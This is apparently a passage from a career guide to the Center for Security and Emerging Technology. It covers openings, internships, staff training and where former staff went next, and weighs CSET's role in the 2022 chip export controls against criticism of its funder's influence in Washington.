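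| Comfort with technical literature | A section of the memo that compares two engineering papers on the power use of AI chips |

Maria could write in her letter that a third of the data centres in her list had never applied for a grid connection, and that CSET could use the same check to test companies' claims about how fast they will expand. That would answer all three of CSET's questions: what interests her, where she would fit and what she can already do. A letter saying that she is passionate about AI and has strong analytical skills would be weaker.

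Maria has never worked on AI models and has no master's degree. The degree is one of three preferred qualifications, and CSET says its ideal candidate would have at least one or two of them. She already has one, a university course in econometrics. Her lack of AI experience is a bigger problem. She could admit it in a sentence and point to the engineering papers as evidence that she can learn. She is also eight months short of the three years listed in Georgetown's version of the notice, so she emails CSET before she applies.

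### What is open now

The Research Analyst round has closed, and CSET said it would contact the applicants it selected. In autumn 2026 it was also looking for someone to lead its work on national security applications of AI. CSET's careers page listed a deadline of 5 October and the 80,000 Hours job board listed 19 October, perhaps because CSET had extended the deadline, but both dates have passed.

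The job of Frontier AI lead may still be open, as 80,000 Hours was still listing it in October 2026. Georgetown University's *Research or Senior Fellow* (2025) gave an opening date of 13 October 2025 and a deadline four weeks later, but CSET now reviews applications as they arrive. CSET has not said why the search has taken so long. Part of the reason may be that AI companies can pay people with this expertise far more than $190,000.

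These vacancies also affect junior staff, because CSET's analysts report to the head of their area. In June CSET was recruiting analysts for both areas, so some of them may start under a temporary supervisor or under someone who did not choose them. A candidate with an offer should find out who will supervise their first project.

### Other ways in

Master's students at Georgetown can work at CSET as research assistants. CSET had three such posts in autumn 2026: one on how soldiers work with AI systems, one on Project ATLAS, and one sorting more than 14,000 pieces of space debris by type and owner. It hires students only when it needs them, and accepts applications only through the university's internal system. For someone already at Georgetown, this is probably the easiest way to get a CSET project on a CV. Choosing an expensive degree for that reason alone would be risky, because a given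 term may have no suitable post.

CSET has also run a ten-week summer internship for students at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Georgetown students could not apply. CSET paid interns a wage and covered their housing and travel, and each intern worked with a senior researcher on a project that could become a post on CSET's blog. The only interns CSET names are the three from 2024, the programme's first year, and the programme was not on its careers page in autumn 2026. It may have ended, but autumn is early to advertise a summer programme, so interested students could email CSET to check.

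The Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in Washington policy jobs, may be another way into CSET. CSET does not mention it among its current openings, so candidates would need to ask Horizon whether CSET is taking fellows in a given year.

### Training on the job

CSET encourages all employees to spend some of their working time on professional development, such as conferences, courses or a degree, though it doesn't say how much. It also runs introductory sessions on policy and the military, and workshops on writing and data. At a weekly meeting, researchers take turns presenting technical papers so that nobody has to keep up with the whole field alone.

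Early-career analysts have two regular meetings of their own. At the monthly one, they discuss their work and career plans. At the other, two analysts each get 45 minutes to present unfinished research and hear criticism from colleagues in other areas. These presentations may be more useful than the formal courses to someone new to policy research, because they get advice while they can still change the project.

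All of this comes from CSET's own description, which is out of date in places, and there is little independent evidence to check it against. When 80,000 Hours listed CSET in October 2026, the employer-review site Glassdoor had only four reviews of it, averaging 4.1 out of 5.

Help with tuition could be the most valuable benefit for an analyst who has only a bachelor's degree. Georgetown's programme can help pay for an advanced degree, and CSET requires a graduate degree for most of its fellow posts. A master's would also cut the experience required of a Senior Research Analyst from five years to two.

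## Where CSET staff went next

CSET describes itself as a "launchpad" for future decision-makers, and in a job notice on On Think Tanks it encouraged Research Fellows to enter public service when they finished. The table shows where ten former staff, from the founding director to junior researchers, went next. Most details come from biographies they supplied to CSET or a later employer, which are good evidence of their job titles but weaker evidence of what they achieved.

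| Person | Job at CSET | What came next | Latest post confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | White House technology and security posts, 2021–2022 | Chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior Fellow | Senior director at the National Security Council under President Biden | Same |
| Ben Buchanan | Senior Faculty Fellow, head of the CyberAI project | White House, 2021–2025, finally as special adviser on AI | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |
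| Saif Khan | Research Fellow | National Security Council, a House committee and the Commerce Department | Fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank |
| Andrew Lohn | Senior Fellow | National Security Council, 2023 | Senior Fellow at CSET again |
| Ryan Fedasiuk | Research Analyst, later senior | State Department, 2022–2024 | Fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Researcher | Founded the Horizon Institute, which runs the Horizon Fellowship | Same |
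| Matt Burtell | Researcher | Congressional fellow for Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025 | Same |
| Channing Lee | Researcher | Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank | Associate director there |
| Jack Corrigan | Researcher on AI and competition | Law school at Michigan (planned) | Non-Resident Fellow at CSET, July 2026 |

Chhabra served a former president and Burtell was on a fellowship, so both posts have presumably ended. Corrigan mentioned law school in a social media profile that appears on Flashes, but he may not have started. Lee's details come from her employer, SCSP.

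Six of the ten went to the executive branch and a seventh went to Congress. At least five of those six have since returned to a think tank or university, after a few years in government at most. Nobody in the table went straight to a company, but that may only be because think tanks publish more staff biographies than companies do.

### Ways into government

A new president chooses people for several thousand jobs, and most of them leave when the president does. CSET announced two staff moves to such jobs in the Biden White House. Matheny took a senior post at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and military affairs. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. According to IFP's *Saif Khan*, Khan was later a counselor to the Secretary of Commerce,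 which is usually a political appointment too. Nobody can plan on getting such a job, because it depends on who wins the election and whom the winners know.

Permanent civil service jobs are open whichever party is in power, and agencies normally fill them by competition. The biographies of the ten don't mention any of them taking such a job after CSET.

Congressional fellowships place specialists in a congressional office or on a committee's staff. According to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, Burtell was one of 14 fellows and worked on AI and competition policy. He has a degree in computer science and mathematics from Yale and had published technical and policy research at CSET. His classmates worked for both parties, and most had been software engineers, data scientists or product managers, so the programme would suit a CSET data analyst better than a China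 specialist who doesn't code. TechCongress also placed six AI security fellows in federal agencies, mostly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced AI models.

The fourth way is an IPA assignment, which CSET arranges for its own staff.

### How an IPA assignment works

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets universities and similar organisations lend employees to federal agencies. CSET calls its version Public Service Fellowships. According to CSET's *Empowering Tomorrow's Leaders*, these postings come in the latter part of a researcher's time at the centre, and CSET says elsewhere that they usually last a year. CSET offers researchers "the opportunity to be considered" for one, so they can't count on getting it.

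The researcher stays on Georgetown's payroll. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government repaid the university at the end of each month. Georgetown describes much the same arrangement for its professors, who often go for a semester or a year, and says private foundations support some of this work.

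A researcher on an IPA assignment keeps their university pay and benefits, and the agency gets a specialist without creating a permanent job. But the researcher has no government job to keep when the assignment ends. Since CSET offers these postings to people close to leaving, a candidate should ask whether CSET will have a place for them afterwards. Lohn went to the NSC under an IPA agreement, according to CSET, and has since returned to lead its CyberAI project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026) dates his White House job to 2023.

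Fedasiuk is the best example for a junior analyst. CSET's fellowship sponsored his job at the State Department, according to his CNAS biography, *Ryan Fedasiuk*. He stayed from 2022 to 2024, so a posting can apparently last longer than a year. According to his Federalist Society biography, he helped launch the department's China office and was the government's main contact with the Chinese embassy.

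But Fedasiuk had more experience than a typical beginner. He had already worked at three other policy organisations in Washington, and he has a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown, where he also studied Chinese. CSET's *Ryan Fedasiuk* page lists dozens of reports, articles and datasets that he worked on, most of them from 2020 to 2022.

In July 2026 CSET named only one serving fellow, Josh Goldstein, a Research Fellow posted to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CSET had about 49 resident staff at the time. If one posting a year is normal, most analysts will never get one, though CSET may have sent more people in other years.

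### From chip research to chip controls

The export controls of October 2022 are CSET's best claim to have changed policy through both its research and its staff. There is strong evidence of what CSET staff wrote and where they went next, but much weaker evidence that either led to the controls.

In December 2019, Khan published a CSET memo on the choke points that the US and its allies could use to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. CSET describes him as a former intellectual property lawyer with a decade of experience and two physics degrees. He later mapped the chip supply chain and testified about it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

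Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, when Biden took office. Khan also went to the NSC, where he worked on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new export controls. They restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and make high-end chips, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023). CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called them the most expansive export control action in decades.

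In its 2023 annual report, CSET said its research was the first to highlight how important cutting-edge chips are for AI and national security. That is a very broad claim, and CSET offered no evidence for it. It was more careful about the chip controls themselves, saying that its work had informed several administrations' thinking on chipmaking equipment, and that it turned to Chinese access to cloud computing once the government had moved to control chips. This fits Toner's account that CSET's early research focused on equipment.

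But CSET had worked on both halves of the rule, equipment and advanced chips. While at CSET, Khan also worked on a proposal for several countries to control both. In June 2022, four months before the rule, CSET published *Silicon Twist*, a study by Fedasiuk and others of how China's military gets its high-end chips.

Khan had argued that the US should want China to keep relying on the US and other democracies for advanced chips. Controls on equipment serve that aim, as Toner also argued, but a ban on the chips themselves may undermine it by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from local suppliers.

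Others also have a good claim to credit for the policy. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, discussed the rule at the think tank CNAS three weeks after it came out (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He said it was part of a China policy review he had announced to Congress in July and described it as "business as usual" for his bureau, according to the Export Practitioner (2023). Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the controls. The Washington Examiner reported that the news site Semafor gave similar credit to Buchanan. They could all be right, since many officials work on a rule of this size.

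The government was also moving in this direction before CSET existed. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the first Trump administration had acted against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in about 2018. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* notes that Biden signed a law to subsidise American chip factories on 9 August 2022, about two months before the October rule, and that BIS issued another set of technology controls three days after the signing.

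We don't have a memo, draft or official's account that traces any part of the rule to CSET's work. Khan's biographies don't date his time at the NSC, so we can't tell whether he was there while officials were writing the rule. CSET probably contributed, because its founding director and some of its senior staff had joined the White House before the rule came out. We don't know how much the rule would have differed without them.

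CSET kept ties with the officials involved. It hosted Estevez for a public discussion that December (*Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez*), and he now sits on its advisory board. Such access may help an analyst more than a share of the credit for the rule would.

### Criticism of the funder's influence

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, said the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and had ties to leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The worry was that one donor's view of AI would reach lawmakers through staff who appeared to be neutral experts.

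Zwetsloot, who founded Horizon, had worked at CSET, and Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both. The foundation incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave it almost $3 million for the class of 2022, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview with him, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Zwetsloot described Horizon's role as mainly cultural, saying that technologists and government hiring managers come from different worlds and often fail to find each other. That is a fair explanation of why an office might want a fellow, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who chooses and pays for the fellows.

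In 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about IPA assignments. He argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy. In an April 2026 article on the same subject, the Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had hired Buchanan from CSET, and that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls.

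Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules, and that he took orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The paper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none. It also acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean the centre or its donors were dictating anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

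Two facts weaken the charge against Buchanan. The government repaid Georgetown for his salary while he worked in the White House, and Khan's first paper on chip controls came out more than a year before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the investment can't have been the reason for it. Moskovitz also moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

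The more general criticism is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to prepare people for government, and it did. Those people may have given honest advice, but someone with a different view of AI and no rich donor would have had a harder time getting the same access. New staff can expect questions about this, especially from Republicans. The criticism doesn't seem to keep them out of Republican offices, though, as Burtell went to work for a Republican senator only months after Cruz's letters.

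### How typical these careers are

CSET doesn't appear to publish the share of its staff who go into government. By contrast, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the Horizon programme had stayed in policy or public service. However, Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, and "policy" could include a job at another think tank.

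The ten people in the table are not a fair sample, because a White House adviser's biography is easy to find and that of a former analyst who left policy altogether probably isn't. An archived copy of CSET's staff page from January 2022 shows 14 people, only two of whom were on the July 2026 list. None of the other 12 is in the table. Two of them, Dahlia Peterson and Husanjot Chahal, were Research Analysts, and a new analyst would learn more from what they did next than from Matheny's career.

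Many of CSET's senior people, including Matheny, had also held senior government posts before they arrived. The 2022 page listed a former chief judge of the military appeals court, a former under secretary of Homeland Security and a former national counterintelligence officer. People with that experience could probably have returned to government from any respectable institution.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and similarly concluded that the post had mostly reinforced the careers they already had. The comparison is loose because these officers were much more senior than a CSET analyst.

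Khan is the best evidence that CSET can change a career. He came from private legal work, wrote about a neglected subject just before it became urgent, and was soon advising on it in the White House. Some of that was luck, since a new analyst who picks a neglected subject can't control when officials will start to care about it.

An applicant could use the alumni page on CSET's website to look up former Research Analysts and ask a few of them how they found their next job. Those who didn't go into government may be the most useful to talk to.

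### After the change of administration in 2025

President Trump ordered a freeze on most federal civilian hiring when he took office in January 2025, and his administration later cut staff at many agencies. Buchanan worked at the White House from 2021 to 2025 and is now a professor at Johns Hopkins, according to AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*.

For a while, people were moving from government to Georgetown. Nextgov/FCW's *Georgetown leverages ex-fed tech experts with new fellowship program* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the university had created fellowships for former federal technology staff. The fellows included policy experts from the Commerce Department and the White House, and former chief technologists of two regulators. Experienced people like these may now be competing with CSET's analysts for think-tank jobs.

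The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is one of the most obvious federal employers for an AI analyst. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Temporary placements have held up better. TechCongress placed another class of fellows with members of both parties in January 2026 (*January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*), and CSET still had Goldstein at a federal agency that July. An agency that can't create a permanent job may still be able to borrow someone for a year if it has the money to reimburse the university.

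The next new president is due to take office in January 2029, so someone who joined CSET in early 2027 would have almost two years to publish before then. Khan's first CSET paper was only about 13 months old when Biden's team arrived.
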